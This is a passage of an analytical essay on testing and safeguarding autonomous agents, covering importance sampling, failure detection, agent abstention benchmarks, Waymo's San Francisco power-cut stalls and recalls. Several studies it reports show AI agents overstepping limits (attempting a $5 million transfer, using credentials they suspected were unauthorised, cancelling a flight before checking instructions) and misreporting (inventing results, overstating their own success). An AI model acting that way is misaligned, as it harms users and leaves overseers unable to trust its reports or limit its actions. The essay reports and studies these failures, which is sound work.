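This approach was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents working on real projects, with failures sorted into 538 categories. Certifying a chance below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Using a cheap automatic judge and checking only some of its verdicts reduced the number of reliable labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but increased the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

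Ten per cent is a lenient standard. By the same reasoning, showing that the chance of a new failure is below one in a million requires at least three million sessions, even if no new failure appears. Li and colleagues prove that the chance eventually falls to zero, but only if the possible outputs can in principle be listed. Without that condition, new kinds of failure could keep appearing at a steady rate indefinitely. An open environment may well be like that in practice, because changes in the world will add possible outputs long before testers have worked through the list.

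### Making rare events common

If a hazard is too rare to wait for, developers can simulate it more often than it occurs and correct for this afterwards. The technique is called *importance sampling*. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $S(x)$ its probability in the simulator. Each simulated crash then counts not as 1 but as

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{S(x)}.$$

If a pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving car on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits one in ten of these pedestrians, the crash rate is one per million trips. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of ordinary simulated trips needed to estimate a probability $p$ to within a relative error $\epsilon$ as about $1/(p\epsilon^2)$. Estimating this crash rate to within 4.4% would take about 500 million trips.

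Now let the pedestrian step out on half of the simulated trips. In 10,000 trips there will be about 5,000 pedestrians and 500 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, so the estimated rate is

$$\frac{500 \times 0.00002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

This is the right answer, with the same 4.4% error, from one fifty-thousandth of the trips.

The method can go badly wrong when the designers overlook a cause of crashes. Suppose mattresses falling off lorries cause one more crash per million trips, but the simulator leaves them at their natural frequency. There is a 99% chance that the 10,000 trips include no such crash, in which case the estimate is half the true rate. If one does occur, on a trip without a pedestrian, it has a weight of about 2 and makes the estimate roughly a hundred times too high.

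O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to search for dangerous situations. It simulated highway traffic, picked out the runs in which the car came closest to a collision, made similar situations more likely, and repeated the process. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. The gain is much smaller than in the pedestrian example because danger on a real highway depends on the positions, speeds and habits of many drivers at once. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of such variables, which is why most tests of this type cover short scenes with few road users.

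Something similar works for language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's parameters to make a chosen event more likely in its output, then weighted the results by their probability under the original model. For the simplest events they tested, which were rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, which is small, and the researchers chose events whose true probability they could check.

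An operator with millions of users could use such a method to estimate how often an agent will delete a database. But somebody first has to specify the event, so the method cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has considered. Good–Turing estimates how often new kinds of failure will occur but does not identify them.

### Waymo's collection of hard cases

Developers can also search their recordings for unusual scenes. Waymo has released 4,021 clips of difficult driving, about 12 hours in all. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. The figure comes from a trial search of 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of those.

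So all the unusual situations together make up 0.03% of the miles, or about one mile in 3,000. The overturned lorry in the earlier example is several thousand times rarer, and 6.4 million miles would more likely than not contain none. The rules also cover things that somebody thought to list, such as animals, debris, cyclists losing control and people directing traffic.

Researchers had usually scored a driving model by the distance between its planned path and the recorded vehicle's path. This penalises a model for swerving left around an obstacle when the driver swerved right. For each clip, Waymo had trained raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model gets a rated path's score if its own path stays close to it. At higher speeds, "close" means within 1 metre sideways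 and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. The score drops quickly beyond these limits. For example, a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores 6.3 at the three-second mark.

No clip scores below 4, even if the model turns right where every rated path turns left. The best model that Xu and colleagues discuss averaged 7.99. A model could average 8 by driving every clip fairly well, or by driving two thirds of them perfectly and getting the rest completely wrong, and the average doesn't distinguish the two. The model also only proposes a path for the five seconds after a recording and never drives it, so the test cannot show whether one mistake leads to another.

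The results give only weak evidence about whether broad pretraining helps. Xu and colleagues suggest that models built on language models make better use of extra driving data because they can reason in writing, and the top model was built this way. But another such model trained on three driving datasets scored 7.56, while a third that used only Waymo's clips scored 7.74. The models also differed in several other ways, so the scores cannot isolate the cause.

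### Scenes no car has recorded

In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator that generates driving scenes instead of replaying recorded ones. The Waymo World Model is a version of Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can ask in plain words for a tornado, an elephant or a flooded street with furniture floating in it. The scene responds to what the car does, so engineers can see where a bad decision leads, which they can't do with a recording.

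A simulator built from data can lack the same things as the data. O'Kelly and colleagues, whose simulator learned how people drive from recordings of highway traffic, acknowledge that its crash probabilities are meaningful only as far as the recordings allow a good estimate of real traffic. Small errors can also lead to an overestimate of safety. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where simulated cars keep slightly different gaps from real ones, which leads to too few crashes.

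Waymo argues that most simulators learn only from a company's own driving, whereas Genie 3 draws on knowledge from outside it. This is convincing for some hazards. The fleet may never have encountered an elephant, but the web has plenty of footage of how elephants look and walk. Much of what a fleet has never encountered does happen elsewhere, if rarely, so a model trained on broader data can fill some of these gaps.

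Simulating rare events with a model trained on video has other limits. Video can show what an elephant looks like, but not how often one blocks a road in Phoenix, so it does not supply the $Q(x)$ that importance sampling needs. It also contains little about how people behave towards a car with nobody in it, such as a road worker who gives up on hand signals and walks over to the window. Where Waymo has no real recording to compare, it has to rely on lidar readings that the model extrapolates from video. If the car's own software has learned from similar video, it may also miss the same things as the model, much as separate web datasets turned out to lack the same concepts. Engineers can also request only the hazards they have thought of.

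Waymo published no figures showing how much these gaps matter. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars* says the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the field has no standard way to measure how well generated scenes cover rare events, how realistic the scenes are, or whether training on them makes a car safer. One useful test would be to take incidents that happened after Waymo trained the simulator, recreate the moments before each one, and count how often the simulator generates a similar incident.

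Until somebody does this, crashes in the simulator are more informative than clean runs. If the car hits a floating sofa in a believable flood, engineers have found a weakness they can study and perhaps fix, whatever the true odds of meeting a sofa. A million generated scenes without a crash show only that the car can handle what the simulator generates, which may not include everything it will meet on the road.

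## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back safely

An agent does not have to handle every situation correctly if it can recognise the ones it cannot handle and do something harmless instead. Its operators would then not need to foresee each failure, and premise 4 would be false. But this requires a detector that works on inputs nobody foresaw and a fallback, such as stopping or asking a person, that is safe when the agent uses it.

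### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest warning sign is low confidence. A classifier gives every possible label a probability, and a monitoring program can raise an alarm when the highest probability falls below a threshold.

The program can also measure how far the network's internal representation of a new input is from those of the training examples, and raise an alarm if even the nearest one is far away. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this on driving scenes and found that representations from large pretrained vision models were clearly the best at revealing a shift from the training data. Broad pretraining can therefore help expose gaps in a narrower system's training data.

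Developers can also run several models and treat disagreement as a warning, assuming that models without a good answer will guess differently. This fails when the models share a mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three leading models predicted whether coding agents would succeed at 100 difficult tasks. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

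Robots need a warning of failure before they finish a movement. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. At each step it calculates a failure score, and if the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, which usually picks a level that only a small share of successful recorded runs, say 5%, exceed. New successful runs will cause false alarms about 5% of the time if they resemble the recorded ones. In unfamiliar surroundings they may not, so the same change that affects the robot can also make the detector less reliable. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered examples makes it more robust.

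Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence and distance do not measure unfamiliarity. A classifier trained on thousands of traffic cones can still be unsure about a half-hidden one, and it may confidently label an unfamiliar object as a cone if it looks enough like one. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and better estimates of uncertainty do not remove the problem.

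For safety, though, what matters is whether the agent is about to make a mistake, on a familiar input or an unfamiliar one.

### Acting more often and erring more often

Wherever developers set the threshold, they trade mistakes against interruptions. Suppose a driverless car meets 900 familiar lane closures and 100 unfamiliar ones. Without help, it would mishandle 1% of the familiar closures and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The table gives invented results for four thresholds, assuming that anyone asked for help always answers correctly.

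| Threshold | Familiar closures flagged | Unfamiliar closures flagged | Requests for help | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0% | 0% | 0 | 49 |
| Loose | 1% | 50% | 59 | 29 |
| Medium | 10% | 80% | 170 | 16 |
| Strict | 40% | 95% | 455 | 7 |

The first 59 requests prevent 20 mistakes, or about one for every three requests. Moving from the medium threshold to the strict one prevents only nine more mistakes and takes 285 more requests. Some mistakes remain even at the strict threshold, mostly at familiar closures that raised no alarm.

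The trade-off is much worse when unfamiliar situations are rare. If only one closure in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the medium threshold produces about 1,250 false alarms for every real one. A person who answers these alarms will find that "carry on" is nearly always the right response, and may stop looking closely.

The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If success is worth $G$ and failure costs $L$, an agent that can decline at no cost should act only if its probability of success $p$ satisfies

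$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the harm from a failure equals the benefit from a success, an agent needs a probability of success $p$ of at least 50% to justify acting rather than falling back. This threshold rises to 99.9% if the harm is 999 times the benefit, and an error of one percentage point in the agent's estimate of $p$ can then lead to the wrong decision.

### Why no detector works everywhere

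A detector has to learn from familiar inputs alone, since the unfamiliar ones are by definition missing from the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, asked when this is possible. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the inputs in use is unfamiliar. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction $F$ of familiar inputs and misses a fraction $M$ of unfamiliar ones, its error rate is

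$$R = (1-\alpha)F + \alpha M.$$

Detection is *learnable* if a single method, given enough familiar examples, gets $R$ close to the best achievable value for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

Fang and colleagues proved that no method can tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap, so the same input is sometimes familiar and sometimes not. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the task is impossible even when the distributions never overlap.

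Suppose a fleet's recordings contain no three-wheeled delivery vans. The vans might be part of ordinary traffic but so rare that the recordings missed them, or they might be a new invention. The data are identical in both cases, so any detector trained on them will misjudge the vans in one. More recordings would settle this case, but in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that infinitely many such pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. They proved that detection can remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and the amount of data needed is allowed to vary with the distributions. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

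Detection becomes learnable with stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples cover more of the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtained positive results for distributions whose probabilities vary smoothly. But covering a region can take exponentially more examples as the number of dimensions grows, which is the same problem as in premise 1.

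These theorems show that a detector's success depends on how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, which nobody can check for inputs that nobody has seen. They do not show that detectors usually fail, and many do reasonably well on standard tests. An elephant on the road is far from anything in ordinary traffic data. A worker's raised hand that means something slightly different from usual is more dangerous, because it resembles ordinary data and gives the car no obvious reason to stop.

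### Whether language-model agents know when to stop

A language model can also state in words how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues found these estimates far too optimistic. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the coding tasks, but when it reviewed the finished patches, it gave them an average 77% chance of being correct. If it earned \$1 for each success and lost \$1 for each failure, it would expect to gain 54 cents per task but would lose 56 cents on average.

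The estimates also barely separated successes from failures. When the models reviewed patches, they gave a successful patch a higher estimate than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, perhaps because seeing a plausible patch raises the estimate even if the patch is wrong. Asking the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. Their estimates fell as they worked, but by about the same amount in tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so a falling estimate was a poor reason to ask a person for help.

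Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of simulated contracts on these \$1 terms, each for a programming task. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them. All the models overestimated their chances, though their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and made almost none. Sonnet had become more cautious overall, which corresponds to a stricter threshold for accepting contracts, but it had hardly improved at telling which tasks it could do.

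Some tasks are impossible or unwise for any agent. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction between two documents. The agent should complete one task in each pair and either decline the other or ask a question about it. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pairs right.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both tasks right |
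|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at declining them. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than their predecessors, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families improved at acting and got worse at abstaining. Stronger models have appeared since, but given these trends, greater ability alone may not close the gap.

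The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models pointed out that a customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after they had already cancelled the customer's flight.

An agent can also notice a problem and still respond wrongly. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 impossible or ambiguous tasks, including a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of them, but it gave up for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 41%. Even if it had detected every obstacle, it would therefore still have responded wrongly to many of these tasks.

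Training and better harnesses can help. In the sandbox study described earlier, training on broken tools raised the share of impossible tasks refused from almost none to almost all. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can teach models to judge which problems they can solve, and that this skill carried over to the unfamiliar settings they tested. Chen and colleagues left the model unchanged and used an automatic search to improve its harness, which raised correct abstention from 45% to 94% on the tasks used in the search.

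In a retail setting, a harness chosen only for abstention did no better than before on new impossible tasks (25%), and its success on new feasible tasks fell from 59% to 28%. A harness chosen for both goals solved 59% of the feasible tasks. Each figure comes from one run of 32 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the drop in feasible tasks solved is large.

### When stopping is dangerous

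A car that stops in a live traffic lane can cause a collision or block an ambulance. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that the industry's standard definition should set a minimum for what qualifies. He says a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not belong in the category of vehicles that need no driver to take over.

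Stopping partway through a task can also be unsafe for software agents. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. The safe place to stop is often before the first irreversible step or after the last one.

Several fallbacks together can be very dependable if they fail independently, but much less so if the same event can make them all fail. Suppose a self-driving car cannot interpret one junction in 100, and remote help is unavailable 1% of the time. If these failures are independent, both would happen at one junction in 10,000. If the same event confuses the car and overwhelms its remote operators, both could happen at nearly one in 100.

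### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these workers do not drive the car but send it advice, after which it normally proceeds.

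In a timeline given to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble in the first few hours of the power outage. At about 3 pm the company began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

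Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. By the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside assistance. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation authority (SFCTA) later described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars, since one car could stop several times. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic.

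The effects on emergency services were still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline, which was the fallback for stalled cars, became overloaded in the same surge.

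### How the backlog grows

A simple queue with invented numbers shows how this can happen to a company that seems to have plenty of staff. A fleet has 800 cars, and each moving car requests help once every two hours, so 400 requests arrive per hour when all the cars are moving. A remote worker takes 30 seconds per request and can answer 120 an hour, so five workers can answer 600.

If requests are independent, the number in an hour varies by about $\sqrt{400} = 20$ either way. Reaching 600 would take a deviation ten times as large. The average wait is about six seconds, and a manager might reasonably conclude that five workers are more than enough.

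Then the lights go out, and every moving car requests help twice an hour. If $n$ cars are waiting, the other $800-n$ send $2(800-n)$ requests per hour, while the workers still clear 600. The queue changes at a rate of

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = 2(800-n) - 600 = 1{,}000 - 2n,$$

so it grows until 500 cars are standing still. At that point a new request waits 500/600 of an hour, or 50 minutes.

| Time since the lights failed | Cars waiting, 5 workers | Cars waiting, 10 workers |
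|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 197 | 79 |
| 30 minutes | 316 | 126 |
| 1 hour | 432 | 173 |
| Eventually | 500 | 200 |

Doubling the staff to ten still leaves a quarter of the fleet stuck, and keeping up would take 14 workers. Alternatively, the original five could cope if each car sent fewer than 0.75 requests an hour.

The model leaves out some things that would make matters worse. A chaotic junction takes longer to assess, and a stopped car can trap others behind it. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the power cut, and suggested that sorting and assigning requests poorly could lengthen delays. Answering requests in order of arrival works badly if the tenth car in the queue is blocking the first nine. Smith also pointed out that if the outage had cut off all wireless communication, no number of remote workers could have helped.

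### What Waymo changed, and what critics said

Waymo said it introduced confirmation requests for dark traffic signals out of caution, when its fleet was smaller. It now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in these requests, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars have more context and send fewer of them. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

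In terms of the earlier table, Waymo loosened the threshold. This is sensible if the cars were already crossing correctly and most of the requests were false alarms. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence for that. If none led to a crash, the true crash rate is probably below about one in 2,300 crossings. But people had confirmed an unknown number of these crossings, so the figure does not show how well the cars cross unaided.

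Critics denied that the event was exceptional. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power "all the time". Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Two months earlier, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Such a drill could have revealed the queue even if nobody had predicted the exact cause.

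According to KQED, Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, but it would not say how many staff it had added for surges or commit to linking its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices. From July, a state law was due to require that first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

Long waits caused trouble again on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. A fallback that is safe for two minutes may become unsafe if it lasts for hours.

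### Limiting where an agent operates

Developers can also keep an agent out of situations it cannot handle. A driverless car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its designers built it for, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. A company might exclude snow, for example, and suspend its service when snow is forecast.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify such a domain. A description can list junctions, rain and pedestrians, but not every appearance and combination of them. Conditions inside the domain also change. Electric scooters arrived on streets where cars already operated, and a detector trained on older data would generally label their riders as pedestrians.

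The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but the car's design is not good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Cones in daylight, which the car handles | An odd trailer that nobody tested, which the car passes safely |
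| **Hazardous** | Snow that hides the lane markings | A new kind of sign that the car misreads |

Developers can fix a known hazard or exclude it from the domain. Because they cannot deliberately do this for hazards they haven't identified, the standard requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring the cars in use for new hazards.

The power cut was only partly unfamiliar. Dark traffic signals were a known scenario, and Waymo had a rule for them, but it had not dealt with hundreds of cars applying that rule at once. A list of scenarios for a single car can miss a hazard that arises only in a fleet.

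Companies usually widen the domain in stages, which limits the harm from each surprise and provides evidence for the next stage. Waymo argued to the regulator that an experienced operator should not have to file a new 30-day attestation each time it changes its domain, because its cars already have a record on the road. This argument is reasonable for a few more streets of the same kind but weaker for a new type of road, since city driving provides little evidence about freeway closures. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars kept meeting unexpected situations.

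### Permissions, undo and approval

Operators of software agents can use permissions to limit what the agents do. The test environments in *AgentAbstain* contain 541 tools, of which 365 only read or check information and 176 change something. An operator could let an agent use the read-and-check tools freely and require a person's approval for the rest. Ordinary software can enforce this rule without relying on the model's judgement, because whether a tool can change a record does not depend on how familiar the task is.

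Limits of this kind catch some failures that the model does not. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, three models tried to send a \$5 million bank transfer when they should have declined, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account lacked the money. A spending limit would have blocked it regardless of the balance.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss $L$ from a mistake, so the agent can safely act with less confidence. A system can keep deleted files for 30 days, or reserve a new flight before cancelling the old one. But nobody can recall an email that a customer has read, so some actions will still need approval.

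If every agent in a company requests approval after the same faulty update, the requests will again form a queue, and the reviewers will fall behind or start approving without reading. A reviewer who sees only a plausible summary may also be reassured as easily as the models that reviewed finished patches.

### Knowing when the boundary has been crossed

A boundary on where a system may operate protects people only if something detects when the system crosses it. A self-driving car can use a map to obey a freeway ban like the one reported in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). But to obey a rule against entering construction closures, the car must first recognise the closure, and its failure to do so may be the problem the rule is meant to solve.

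Excluding a hazard can even increase the risk. Suppose a car trained for snow would mishandle 5% of snowy roads. The company instead excludes snow and stops training for it, so the car now mishandles 50% of the snowy roads on which it fails to detect the snow. If it detects a share $d$ of them and always stops safely, it mishandles a share $0.5(1-d)$ overall. The exclusion helps only if

$$0.5(1-d) < 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad d > 90\%.$$

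With 80% detection, the car would mishandle 10% of snowy roads, twice as many as if the company had kept training for them.

Software permissions have a similar weakness. When the technical limit does not match the intended one, the agent itself must recognise the intended limit and keep to it. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that incident, an agent acknowledged that a proposed use of exposed login credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

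## What driverless cars have shown

Driving is the best-documented practical test of the argument from coverage. Thousands of driverless cars encounter situations that nobody listed in advance, and US law requires their makers to report safety defects.

However, these cars are only partly foundation-model agents. In December 2025 Waymo described a driving model in which two networks interpret sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar readings so that the car can react quickly. The other is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo trained it with Google's Gemini and then on driving data, and uses it for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, which separate software checks.

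Tesla instead uses a single large network that turns camera images into steering and speed commands, without lidar or a detailed map. The network is trained mostly on recordings from customers' cars, so it seems to depend more on the breadth of its driving data and less on knowledge from the web.

Waymo's cars rely partly on models pretrained on web-scale data, and also on maps, hand-written checks and remote staff. When a car makes a mistake, outsiders usually cannot tell which of these caused it.

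### Driving policies under controlled shifts

A controlled experiment can isolate what pretraining adds. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained small driving networks in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from real recordings and redraws the view as the simulated car moves. They described each scene by five factors: rural or urban road, season, weather, day or night, and whether the car shared the road with other cars or with animals.

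Most of the networks trained only on rural roads, on dry summer days, with other cars around. The researchers then changed one, two or three factors. A drive succeeded if it ran for all 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, without a failure such as a collision or leaving the road.

Some networks learned to process images from the driving recordings alone. Others used the output of a large pretrained vision model, which stayed fixed while the driving network trained. The pretrained models were CLIP, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and BLIP-2, which connects an image network to a language model. The table shows the percentage of successful drives and the approximate time to process each image. A vision transformer is a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches.

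| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 41 | 41 | 39 | 7 ms |
| Vision transformer, no pretraining | 63 | 56 | 49 | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer with DINO | 86 | 82 | 85 | 40 ms |
| Vision transformer with CLIP | 87 | 85 | 89 | 67 ms |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 | 89 | 88 | 90 | 2,355 ms |

Pretraining made a very large difference. The network that used BLIP-2 had driven only in summer, yet it completed 99% of its drives in winter snow. The broad pretraining data had apparently filled a gap in the driving data, which counts against premise 3, at least for changes in how a road looks.

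The most robust version uses BLIP-2, which is far too slow for driving. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 68 metres in the time BLIP-2 takes to process one image. DINO is nearly 60 times as fast, and its average success rate was only 4.5 percentage points lower, so a much faster model can provide most of the benefit.

Even with BLIP-2, the network completed only 61% of its drives on urban roads on dry summer days, although only one factor differed from its training. It did better on urban roads at night (85%), where two factors differed. VISTA uses real recordings, so changing a factor usually also means changing the road, and some roads may have been harder. It is therefore difficult to conclude much from the paper's results on combined changes. Averaged over the networks, moving to urban roads reduced success by 31%, driving at night by 31%, and both together by only 29%. If the two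 effects had been independent, the combined loss would have been about 52%. Other pairs of changes reduced success much more than either change did alone. For example, switching from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%.

Mallak and Maalouf also report that training on 14 recordings instead of five raised average success by 11.8 points, but the five came from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets came from summer, the gain was 4.8 points. A network trained on a single autumn recording did almost as well as one trained on five summer recordings (51.5% against 52.4%), so the content of the recordings mattered at least as much as their number. Adding night-time recordings to the BLIP-2 network's training data raised its daytime success on urban roads from 61% to 70%.

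None of the five factors involves a rule of the road. A policy that drove smoothly down a coned-off lane would have passed these tests as long as it hit nothing. The results are good evidence that pretraining helps a car to cope with unfamiliar light, weather and scenery, but they don't show whether it helps a car to do what a lane closure requires.

### The average record

Waymo's safety record is very good on average. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

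The comparison with human drivers depends on which human driving is counted. In a 2025 study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers compared its cars' crash rates with human rates based on police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same areas. They counted only driving on surface streets, gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a crash rate well below it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver in a new car.

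Most of the 270 million miles probably also came from city streets. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, and it stopped them for part of the following spring. The record therefore provides little evidence of how the same software handles a closed freeway lane at 65 miles an hour.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software and vehicles so often that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Freeway driving is an example. The mileage count ends in June, and Waymo finished installing a major update to its freeway software on 29 June. The count therefore includes almost no miles driven with the software that the cars were running when they entered closed lanes that autumn.

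### School buses and flooded roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes Waymo's recall filings, which describe the failures in more detail. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix them remotely with a software update.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a new version of its software that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle. Waymo describes the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety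 Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The first known case came on 22 September, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. None of the cases led to a collision. Engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November all 3,067 cars had a correction that prioritised staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. A change to one part of the software had broken something that worked before.

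On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after every car had received the correction. Waymo had corrected one reason its cars drove past school buses, but there may be others.

Waymo's cars also drove into floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* describes cars getting stuck in Austin and San Antonio, and an empty car washing into a creek.

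NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo cars and describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. As a first remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo added limits for bad weather and changed its cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

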